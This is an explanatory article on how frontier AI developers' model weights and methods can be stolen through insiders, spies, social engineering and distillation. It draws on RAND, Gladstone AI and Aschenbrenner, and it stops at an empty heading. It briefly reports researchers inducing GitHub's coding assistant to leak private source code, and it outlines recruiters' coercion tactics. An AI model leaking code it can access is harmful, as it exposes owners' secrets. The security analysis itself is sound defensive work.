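# Insiders, Spies and Social Engineering as Security Risks for Frontier AI Developers

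## What is being protected, and how people give it away

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organization's secrets steals, leaks or sabotages them, whether deliberately, under pressure or through carelessness. Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access or information. Banks, armies and arms makers have long faced both. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), now face them too, because rivals want their trained models and their know-how for building better ones. Staff handle both every day. People disagree about how much damage a loss would do and how far a company should go to prevent one.

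Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from a study of model theft by the American research organization RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts for it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by another RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the 2024 scheme from models to know-how, with the help of 20 experts in AI and security. Both teams sorted the ways theft could happen and worked out what it would take to stop each kind of thief, but neither tried to measure how often theft happens.

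### Weights and insights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its answers. They are the end product of nearly everything a developer pays for. According to estimates RAND cited in 2024, training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, which is cheap by comparison, and the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which can sometimes be inferred from the weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, says the developer loses control as well as money. Nobody monitors a stolen model, and further training can remove its safeguards.

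An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage at which they help. Some improve training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer it towards the kind they prefer. The rest make a finished model cheaper to run or more capable in use, for example by storing its weights at lower precision. Knowing what does not work matters too, because it lets a rival skip the failed experiments. The team does not count the weights, raw data or anything already public as algorithmic insights.

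A thief who steals a model's weights gets one working model at once. A stolen insight doesn't provide a working model, but a rival with enough chips, data and engineers can apply it to every model it trains afterwards.

They also differ enormously in size. A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers), each stored as one byte, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending that file takes a little more than nine days at 10 megabits a second, but less than two and a quarter hours at a gigabit a second. A defender who can limit how fast data leaves therefore has days in which somebody may notice the theft, and RAND includes limits of this kind, built into the hardware, among its stronger protections for weights. Because a pocket-sized drive also holds a terabyte, the limit works only where nobody can plug one in and walk out with it.

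A one-page description of a training trick, about 3,000 characters long, would cross the same slow line in less than three thousandths of a second. A full training pipeline of 50,000 lines of code, at 40 characters a line, would take under two seconds. Any limit on outgoing data strict enough to catch either one would also stop the company from doing its work. An engineer can remember the trick and explain it in conversation, without using the line at all.

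Insights are harder to contain than weights, and size is only part of the reason. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and let staff use the model through an interface that never shows them the file. But staff cannot apply a method without knowing it, so insights spread to wherever the work is done, including laptops, chat channels, management slides, whiteboards and staff members' memories. A handful of researchers may hold one insight, while a whole engineering department needs another to run the product. Outsiders can work out some insights by watching how a released model behaves, so a rival's sudden grasp of a technique is weak evidence of theft.

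Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It changed the whole field but is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

### Insiders, willing and otherwise

An employee can be a thief for passing on a document that she had every right to read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat anyone with legitimate access who shares an insight with a person without it as acting without authorization. This includes people in very different states of mind.

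A malicious insider acts deliberately. She may want money, a better job at a competitor or revenge on a manager, or she may be serving a cause. "Malicious" is a poor word for someone serving a cause, because she often thinks she is doing right. Recruiters know this, and in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo describes how they build a story around what the employee already believes. Someone who wants AI to be free for all meets an organization that claims to share that aim, and someone who thinks companies hide what their models can do meets a supposed journalist. Recruiters can even tell an employee who fears AI and wants it to slow down that a leak would remove the companies' financial incentive.

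A coerced insider acts because somebody threatens her or her family. According to Nevo, this usually begins with a friendly approach rather than an ultimatum from a stranger. The recruiter asks for small favours that break a rule nobody takes very seriously, then for slightly larger ones. When the employee balks, he reveals whom he works for and threatens her with how her employer or the police would now view the earlier favours. A careless employee can therefore end up coerced without ever having decided to betray anyone.

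Careless insiders do not mean to help an outsider. They keep an extra copy of the code on a personal laptop, set the wrong permissions on a shared folder, or talk too freely after a conference paper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat two figures from the 2024 study: 57 per cent of employees write passwords on sticky notes, and 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, contain an unprotected password, key or similar secret. These figures describe workers and programmers in general, and AI researchers may do better or worse.

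An outsider can gain an insider's access by deceiving staff. Typically, the attacker sends a message that seems to come from a colleague or the IT department and persuades the recipient to reveal a password or click a link. Many companies defend against this with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but slightly more advanced deception defeats its most common forms. Deception is somewhat easier in AI research because the culture values openness, so a stranger's technical question looks like professional interest. Remote work also makes it easier, since staff at home can't ask a colleague in person whether they really sent an email.

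The distinction between these people matters because they require different remedies. The prospect of prison may deter a thief but not someone who doesn't know she is leaking information.

### Seven routes through people

Human intelligence means collecting secrets through people rather than machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack and classify seven as human intelligence, which the experts they consulted treated as the most serious category. The researchers group social engineering with stolen passwords instead, because the deceiver usually wants a login.

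The most familiar route is bribery and cooperation, in which the attacker pays or persuades an employee to help. Ana Montes, one of Nevo's examples, had a clerical job at the US Department of Justice and spoke openly against American policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed and recruited her without having to lie to her. From 1985 to 2001 she passed it American secrets, including the identities of undercover officers. Extortion uses a threat instead of a reward, and the threat may be physical, legal or financial. Seduction is slower, because an agent starts a romantic or sexual relationship and maintains it to learn what the partner knows. Frontier AI researchers form a small community and attend the same conferences, so finding the right person to approach is not hard.

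Instead of recruiting an existing employee, an attacker with patience and money can place its own person in the job. In candidate placement, an intelligence service trains someone already loyal to it until she is a strong applicant for a sensitive post. Nevo's historical example is Kim Philby, whom Soviet intelligence recruited in his Cambridge days and steered towards the most secret parts of the British state. How often this happens today is unknown. Few organizations can afford it, and when a case is discovered, both sides prefer to keep it quiet.

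Organizational leverage targets the company as a whole. An investor or donor offers money on terms that look innocent, then uses the company's dependence on that money to force access. Ordinary business dealings can serve a similar end. The US Department of Justice, for example, has accused the Chinese firm Huawei of using them to steal trade secrets.

The two remaining routes are former employees and elicitation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added both in 2026 because they matter mainly for secrets that a person can remember. Someone who leaves for a competitor takes what she remembers with her, including her tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people hold but cannot easily write down. She may not realize that some of what she knows belongs to her old employer. Elicitation means drawing information out in ordinary conversation, for example at a poster session, at a dinner or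 in an online forum. The questioner makes sharing feel natural, and the other person never learns that the conversation had a purpose.

These two are awkward because they closely resemble normal life. Researchers change jobs all the time, and a conference would be pointless if nobody discussed technical work. Forbidding shop talk, unlike forbidding bribe-taking, would require a company to give up something it values.

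Most of the examples behind the list come from government espionage, so they show that the methods work on people with secrets. They provide little evidence of how often anyone tries these methods on AI companies.

### Who wants it

States have the widest range of motives. A government may want a military or economic advantage, or a way around a shortage of chips, since better methods get more out of the same hardware. Competitors want to save money and years of work. Criminal groups steal what they can sell or hold to ransom, and Nevo says amateurs break into systems for fun surprisingly often. A terrorist group might want a capable model with its safeguards removed. Employees have their own motives, including money, career, grievance and conviction, and can act on them without an outside sponsor.

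### Five grades of attacker, five levels of protection

Calling a company secure means little without specifying the attacker. RAND therefore divides attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, defined by the staffing and budget available for a single operation. The names are only illustrations. Each grade has a matching security level, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) from insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5).

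| Grade | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Matching levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | WSL1, ISL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs | WSL2, ISL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organizations; also insiders | WSL3, ISL3 |
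| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with a state's resources | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | WSL4, ISL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the strongest states | WSL5, ISL5 |

Besides having more money than attackers at the level below, OC4 attackers employ specialists in human intelligence and physical break-ins alongside hackers, can intercept communications, and have legal cover at home. This is the highest level most countries can reach, while the strongest can run over a hundred such operations a year.

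Each security level is defined by the attacks a system can withstand. A level 1 system can likely thwart OC1, a level 2 system can likely thwart most of what OC2 attempts, and so on up to level 4. A level 5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. The weaker wording is justified because little is known about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some experts Nevo's team consulted thought ordinary good practice would stop even the best state services, while others thought nothing physically possible would. Nevo rejects the first view and thinks the second is slightly overstated, since states have tried and failed to get some secrets.

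The levels are cumulative, and those for insights build on those for weights. ISL3, for example, includes everything in WSL3 and adds to it, partly because a thief who has the weights can infer some of the design ideas from them. A company may still choose different levels for the two, such as WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights if it judges that attackers mainly want the weights.

The table places the insider at OC3 with the crime syndicates, although a lone researcher has no ten-person team, no million dollars and perhaps no hacking skill. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures overlap only in part. The two threats are also alike in practice, as Nevo explains to Rodriguez and Harris. A syndicate may get through the outer defences with a zero-day, a software flaw that the defender does not yet know about, and the researcher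 is already behind those defences. In both cases the company has to assume that its first barrier has failed and rely on the next.

The grade thus reflects how hard an attacker is to stop. A company at level 2 has claimed no protection against its own staff; RAND leaves insiders out of that level and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system that stops there. Careless employees have no grade because they are not attackers, but an amateur who finds a password can exploit their carelessness as easily as a spy can. OC3 also does not fit every deliberate insider. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or planted combines her own access with that service's money, training and patience, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the main defence against her to levels 4 and 5.

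## The case for treating people as the main weak point

Some of those who worry about theft from frontier developers think staff are a bigger problem than software. In 2022, Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, who studied AI governance, wrote in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that people are usually the weak point of an information system. They noted that the people who hijacked celebrities' Twitter accounts in 2020, by manipulating a handful of employees, were probably teenagers. Foreign intelligence services can do far more, and Ladish and Heim expected them to take a growing interest in AI companies.

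### Secrets that fit in a conversation

The best-known statement of the case is "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. As a researcher at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner had written an internal memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the American firm Gladstone AI. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive around 2027, and that the Chinese government would try to steal it.

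His argument begins with the value of algorithmic insights, which he calls algorithmic secrets. He estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 a year, which compounds to 10 over two years and 100 over four. He expects American companies to be years ahead if they can keep their methods secret, so he considers the secrets worth as much as having a cluster of chips 10 to 100 times larger. He also estimates that American limits on chip exports raise Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold. By his figures, one year's worth of leaked methods would offset that increase.

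The rate is well supported. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power required for language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. But this rate covers all progress, including published research. The secrets can be worth only the part of that progress that a rival could not have read about or worked out for itself.

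Aschenbrenner conceded that a thief who took GPT-4 in 2024 would not gain much. He was more worried about the methods for building AGI, which he believed the companies were inventing then. He therefore thought those methods needed strong protection years before model weights did.

Most of the feats he attributes to foreign intelligence services are technical, such as taking over an iPhone with only its phone number or getting into the isolated computers of a nuclear weapons programme. He gives one line to planting spies and seducing, cajoling or threatening employees, which he says happens on a large scale but less publicly. In 2024 he thought China's leaders had not yet grasped what AGI would mean. Once they did, he expected them to commit billions of dollars, thousands of staff and perhaps special forces, which is more than RAND assumes for OC5, its highest grade of attacker.

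He writes that thousands of the companies' employees had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks and few internal limits on who knew what. Staff talked about their work at San Francisco parties, and a passer-by could look in through the office windows. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly every author of Google's Gemini paper offering a senior job. Some of this is hearsay, and he gives no source for the rest. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because perhaps only a few dozen people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, and a company could vet and monitor that many. He points out that employees of quantitative trading firms could also give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet those firms keep their secrets.

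The last step in his argument is that security able to withstand a state takes new hardware, new buildings and years of practice. A company that starts late will therefore reach AGI before it can protect the system, and will have to choose between going ahead, which hands the system to China, and waiting, which may mean losing the lead. RAND's 2026 study supports him at least on lead times. It says that the isolated facilities, cleared staff and separate supply chains of the highest security level can take years to arrange, and it advises any company that might need them to start planning now. It takes no position on which companies will need them.

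Critics told Aschenbrenner that strict security would slow American research. He replied that a 10 per cent slowdown hurts a company that accepts it alone, but that the country is better off if every company accepts it, because keeping an advantage that grows at 90 per cent of full speed is better than keeping none. This holds only if everything leaks without strict security and little leaks with it, and he asserts both without showing that they are true.

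His historical example has a similar gap. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could serve in a reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure to check against, and his error helped misdirect the German bomb project. The example shows how much one small fact can matter, but Fermi withheld a publication, and no spy was trying to get the measurement out of him. Ladish and Heim list the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme that followed, among the attempts at secrecy that failed.

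Events since 2024 have given the argument mixed support. Harris and Harris credit three conceptually simple techniques with making DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, more than ten times as efficient in its use of computing power. That fits Aschenbrenner's claim that a few compact ideas can substitute for a much larger cluster. But DeepSeek's progress counts against his claim that China would run out of useful training data and stall unless it obtained American breakthroughs in areas such as reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its own account of using reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe its models as competitive with leading American ones on several benchmarks. Harris and Harris suspect that stolen American secrets reach firms like DeepSeek, though they say they have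 no specific information about which firms receive them.

Aschenbrenner's most specific forecast was that the companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. This is hard to score because a competent theft may leave no public trace, and a Chinese company that uses a method may have discovered it independently. His description of the companies' habits is partly out of date. Harris and Harris found in 2025 that most American frontier developers had improved their security somewhat, but judged it still too weak to keep out a state.

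### What staff told Gladstone AI

Gladstone AI, which advises US federal agencies, has used interviews to make the main published attempt to learn what the companies' own staff have seen. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run it, investigated the national security side of frontier AI from 2022 to early 2024 in coordination with the State Department, and met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. For the 2025 report, they and their colleagues interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at AI companies, intelligence professionals and former state hackers. Nearly all of these people speak anonymously.

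Some of them describe things they saw themselves. A former OpenAI researcher told the team about two flaws in the company's systems. One opened access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers unnoticed. He said that managers and security staff had known about both for months without acting, and he did not know whether anyone had since fixed them. Jeremie Harris told The Washington Times (2024) about researchers who worked on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks. The Harrises, who were outsiders, were already hearing about confidential training runs through friends in 2020.

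Other witnesses allege spying that they may not have been able to observe. Insiders in the first investigation said that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher repeated a joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of its work. In the second investigation, a former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence judged that China had almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier developers, and severely. Harris and Harris conclude that we should assume the Chinese government knows all of those companies' algorithmic secrets, because the secrets are so easy to steal.

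That conclusion goes too far, because a company that spies could easily penetrate has not necessarily been penetrated. Edouard Harris tells of a security official who made the opposite mistake and ruled out Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled his company's work. A careful thief would avoid revealing what it took, so the lack of a similar model gave the official no good reason to feel safe.

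Anonymity makes the larger claims harder to assess. Readers can't tell whether five witnesses saw five incidents or heard the same rumour, and staff who are unhappy with their employer's security are more likely to talk to investigators. An ordinary researcher would seldom learn of a successful theft by a state, and an official who did could not publish the proof. People also make confident claims that no witness supports. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen saying that China downloads all American AI research every night, which Andreessen himself calls an assumption.

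Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that Chinese services coerce people with relatives in China, including some US citizens. The pressure starts with limits on a relative's healthcare or career and can escalate to confiscating property, imprisoning family members and intimidating the target on American soil. A senior researcher at one developer said that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. This indicates how many people a foreign service might try to pressure, but not how many have faced pressure or given in. Their report also calls Chinese researchers invaluable to American AI.

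The State Department told The Washington Times that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind said it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The interviews are decent evidence that security was lax in 2024, since several people describe practices they could see for themselves, but weak evidence that China already has everything.

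### What twenty experts judged feasible

RAND's 2026 study also keeps its experts anonymous, but it discloses their number, their specialties and the questions the researchers asked. The 20 experts judged which routes to an algorithmic insight are feasible for which grades of attacker. They received worksheets two weeks before a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten attended, and the other ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

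For each method of attack, the experts judged, yes or no, whether it was feasible and whether a defender could mitigate it. The team combined these answers into scores from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. It then compared the attackers' scores with the defences' scores to find where its draft security levels were too weak or too strong. Because the answers were only yes or no, a high score for an attacker presumably means that most experts thought the attack feasible. It does not mean they thought it easy, common or likely to succeed.

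The experts worried most about human intelligence, especially employees letting things slip in conversation, which technical controls can't prevent. They also rated several methods as feasible even for OC1, the amateur with $1,000 and a few days. These included social engineering and exploiting former employees' knowledge, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered software components. According to the researchers, such attacks require little skill because they succeed mainly through failures in the defender's people and procedures.

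How much weight this deserves depends partly on who was in the group. It included four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence and three in hardware security, but only one AI researcher and one expert in AI safety. People whose job is to defend against spies may overestimate how common spying is, though they also know more than most about how spies work. A panel with more AI researchers might have better understood how insights move around a company and which ones an outsider could learn in casual conversation.

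The experts overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence were primary risks, though they disagreed on other questions. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. Because both groups agreed about insiders and human intelligence, it is less likely that the three human intelligence specialists alone account for the result.

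But the ratings don't clearly place people above software. Attacks through software suppliers also scored highly for every grade of attacker, and the special emphasis on human intelligence came from the discussions. The study was also about insights rather than model weights. Staff may be a less dominant route to weights, because a thief still has to get them off a guarded server.

### If software becomes harder to attack

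Attackers could shift their focus from software to people as AI gets better at finding and repairing software flaws. At present an attacker can buy a zero-day for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the platform, and may be able to use it for years. An older RAND study, cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, found that an average of 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer finding such a flaw and an outsider disclosing it. If AI systems closed most flaws within days, a zero-day would be worth far less, and the attacker would have more reason to spend the money on an employee instead.

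Security Boulevard (2026) published a version of this substitution argument in April. The article argues that attackers look for the best return, so when software becomes more contested they will move to communications, where they can exploit trust. Two security vendors go further. Dune Security's *Social Engineering Is About to Be the Only Game in Town* makes the claim in its title, and Doppel's *The Technical Wall and the Human Door* (2026) predicts a similar move. Both cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Both vendors sell protection against deception, so they gain if customers believe them.

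The argument depends on AI repairing flaws faster than attackers can use them, and that has not happened yet. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes AI finding and fixing flaws before software reaches its users, but only as a possible future. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* says that AI systems are not yet very good at patching. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (July 2026) reported that Microsoft had issued fixes for more than 600 flaws in a single month, a record, and that organizations may have only hours to install a fix before somebody exploits the flaw. For now, an attacker with good AI tools has little reason to stop attacking software.

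Attackers already target people. An opinion piece in Washington Technology (2026) notes that a widely shared report on Mythos concedes in its appendix that most of the gravest recent incidents involved misused credentials, social engineering or compromised suppliers rather than unknown flaws. This supports the view that people are already a main weak point, but it also means that less of the predicted shift toward attacking people is still to come. AI is also making deception cheaper. Hugh Thompson, who chairs the RSA Conference on security, says in Fortune (2026) that AI lowers the cost and skill needed for a customized attack on almost any organization.

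The substitution argument matters more for weights than for insights. Someone who wants the weights must get into a server, and can do so through a software flaw or an employee's login, but someone who wants a training trick could always ask a person who knows it.

Automation may also help the defender. If AI systems do more of the research, a company will presumably need fewer people with access to its secrets, leaving fewer for a spy to bribe or deceive. A reader commenting on Ladish and Heim's essay describes an extreme version, in which software runs all the infrastructure and any change needs approval from more people than the number of moles the company expects to have.

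But the AI systems would then need the access that people gave up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant able to read all of a company's code may reveal one team's methods to an employee on another. They report that in 2025 researchers showed an attacker could make GitHub's assistant leak private source code. Aschenbrenner expects companies to run automated researchers on the large clusters that normally serve finished models. He fears companies will guard these clusters less well than the ones used for training. The weights would then be stored on more machines, even if fewer employees could reach them.

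## The case that theft changes little, and the case against secrecy

People who doubt the case for much stricter security at frontier developers tend to mix two objections. One is that theft changes little, because rivals learn most of what they need by open means. The other is that theft is dangerous but secrecy, the usual defence against it, does more harm. These objections lead to different advice. Someone who thinks theft changes little would spend less on guards, vetting and locked servers, while a critic of secrecy may want the model weights locked up and object only when a company hides what its models can do.

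### Learning without stealing

Machine learning developed as an open science. In the early 2020s, a commenter who worked in computer security argued that AI researchers rarely learn anything from leaked trade secrets. They can read most of what they need on arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers. The commenter thought tighter security across the field would be a waste of time, and did not expect progress toward AGI alone to change that.

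The leading American companies now publish much less about their best models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data. Rivals can't look up unpublished methods, and those are the ones Aschenbrenner wants to protect. The argument that rivals can learn from published papers is stronger for older methods and for companies that still publish. DeepSeek has described how it trained a reasoning model, and several Chinese companies release open models, whose weights anyone can download. A lagging company can use published papers and open models to get close to the frontier, but not to reach it.

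Staff who change employers also take know-how with them. Sceptics argue that no company can stop this, so the knowledge will spread even without spying. But it spreads only to employers that researchers are willing to join, so it probably does more to narrow the gaps between American companies than to help a foreign state.

Stolen knowledge may also do little for a rival that lacks chips and money. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what atomic spying suggests about AI, ties the value of theft to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that existing techniques will eventually produce transformative AI if companies make the networks large enough. If the hypothesis is right, chips and money determine the pace of progress, and AI has no compact secret comparable to a bomb design. A spy could still steal useful details of how a company prepares its data or assembles its computing power,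 since even firm believers in scaling admit that copying a large project takes a lot of tweaking. Research taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on, would be much harder to steal.

The argument from computing power has two weaknesses. First, stolen information can make a scarce resource go further. The plutonium bomb design did this for the Soviet Union, which was short of good uranium ore, and leaked training methods would do it for a company short of chips. Second, the argument is weaker for stolen weights than for stolen insights, because a thief who has the weights doesn't need chips to train the model, although serving millions of users would still take a lot of them.

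Sceptics can answer that a stolen model soon goes out of date. How soon depends on how far behind the thief was and how fast the leading developers are moving, and evidence from 2026 gives a rough idea of both.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's outputs to copy some of its abilities. The company can do this without a spy, using only accounts and a great many well-chosen questions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Some answers could serve directly as training examples. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which gave DeepSeek scores for training its own model. When Anthropic released a new model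 during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, whereas a thief who had stolen the old model's weights would have had to steal the new model's as well.

Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba, citing 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks of spring 2026. The American think tank SCSP collects the figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* and notes that they are Anthropic's own allegations, which nobody has independently verified. China's government rejects such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

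How much the copying helps is disputed. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, give it the most weight. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and says distillation is the core of those companies' development strategy, making it much quicker and cheaper for them to train a frontier model. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the effort a company puts into copying shows how much it hoped to gain, and the actual benefit could be smaller.

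The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly copied from to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out in January of that year, so GPT-5 can at most have helped a later version. DeepSeek's progress caused the most alarm in Washington, yet the company accounts for about 150,000 of the roughly 45 million exchanges that Anthropic has counted, or a third of one per cent. It may have relied more on other companies' models. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the Chinese companies' gains "meaningful" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic could not say precisely how large they were.

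Several people who follow Chinese AI closely think distillation has a smaller effect. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) grants that outputs from a frontier model give a new reasoning model an efficient start, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to those outputs would be only a temporary setback, worse for independent start-ups than for large firms with plenty of their own data. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for most of what people now call distillation. He adds in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models are now strong enough to act as teachers, so a company no longer needs Claude or GPT to distil. Training the same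 model with and without the American outputs would settle the matter, but only the Chinese companies can do that.

The gap between the two countries' best models gives a less direct measure. SCSP uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and then grew to about 9 by November. A later comparison puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 at 158. Chinese companies make the strongest open models, so these figures also show roughly how far open models trail closed ones. They can't show why the gap narrowed because, as SCSP warns, they don't separate Chinese engineering from copying. SCSP also estimated the earlier values by eye from a chart.

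The American frontier rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 with Fable 5 in June 2026, or around 15 points a year. At that pace, a rival 5 points behind that stole the leading public model would skip about four months of progress, and the leader would need about as long to restore the gap. That is a modest gain from a difficult theft, particularly if distillation already offers part of it.

Theft can matter more for unreleased models, because outsiders have no access to them and so cannot distil from them. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that a frontier capability exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. If a rival is four months behind the public models and those are three to nine months behind the internal ones, stealing an internal model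 would move the rival forward by seven to thirteen months. This estimate is crude and rests partly on one man's guess, but it shows how theft can matter a great deal even when public models are close in capability. Kokotajlo also expects companies to keep their strongest systems secret for longer as they approach AGI, which would increase the time a rival could gain by stealing one.

Companies are also trying to stop rivals from distilling their models. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. According to Tom's Hardware, rivals can get round such measures by buying logs of other people's conversations with a model. If the defences succeed, a rival that had relied on distillation will have more reason to steal. Anthropic says distillation at this scale also takes advanced chips, so losing either distillation or theft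 as an option would hurt a company short of chips.

The sceptics have a strong case about methods that are already public and models already on sale, but a weaker one about what companies keep internal. The most capable companies now keep more internal than they did when sceptics first made the argument from papers.

### How secrecy grows

Alex Wellerstein, a historian at the Stevens Institute of Technology, wrote *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), he says that written information is rarely enough to build a complicated technology, because people also need the skills and industry to use it. He doesn't think written secrets usually determined whether a country got the bomb.

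Wellerstein then explains that secrets accumulate because officials decide whether to release facts one at a time. Releasing a single technical fact has a small benefit, perhaps slightly better work in solid state physics. In the worst case, it helps a terrorist or a hostile state, and nobody can take it back. Keeping the fact secret for a few more years looks sensible, and Wellerstein does not call that bad logic. But repeated over many facts, the same decision produces an enormous collection of secrets, most of them unimportant. Few people inside the system have experience of checking what outsiders already know, so they go on guarding things that anyone could find on Wikipedia.

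The large number of nuclear secrets does harm that no single secret would do. Most Americans never learned how large the nuclear stockpile had become. Even scholars avoid subjects such as the president's power to order a nuclear strike because they assume too much is secret, although plenty of information is public. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes Wellerstein's advice to other fields to think hard before adopting controls, because "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast."

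American nuclear secrecy has already spread beyond the government's own work. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the government can classify nuclear weapons information that private citizens produced without its help, and that it most recently did so in 2001. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, suggests that the law behind this power, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, may well apply to AI.

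A company's trade secrets are not protected by a classification system backed by criminal law, and they lose value as staff leave and competitors catch up. Wellerstein's history therefore applies most directly to plans that involve the state, such as the one in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* by the political scientist Arnold (2025), another critic of government secrecy. He wants the government to treat the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. He would leave low-risk models unregulated, but under the logic Wellerstein describes, the boundary would tend to shift towards secrecy for more models.

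Wellerstein allows an exception for technologies where the information is itself the finished product, such as the code of a computer virus. Model weights are much the same, but an algorithmic insight is closer to his nuclear secrets because it is no use without skilled people and a large computing cluster.

He also says secrecy might be justified if others are unlikely to discover the information independently, its harmful uses are large compared with its good ones, and it can be controlled. Weights mostly meet the first and last conditions, because nobody will arrive at the same trillion numbers by chance and a company can keep them on a few servers. Insights mostly fail both, so his history supports guarding weights more than it supports hiding methods.

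Wellerstein is less certain than some who cite him. Two reviewers in the H-Diplo and RJISSF *Roundtable 15-11* (2023), a scholarly discussion of his book, point out that he finds the value of secrets "overblown" but admits he still doesn't know whether nuclear secrecy works. He told D'Agostino that the best argument for secrecy is that it gives diplomats time if it makes a bomb slower or more expensive to build. He thought this was hard to prove but not crazy.

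### Problems that outsiders cannot see

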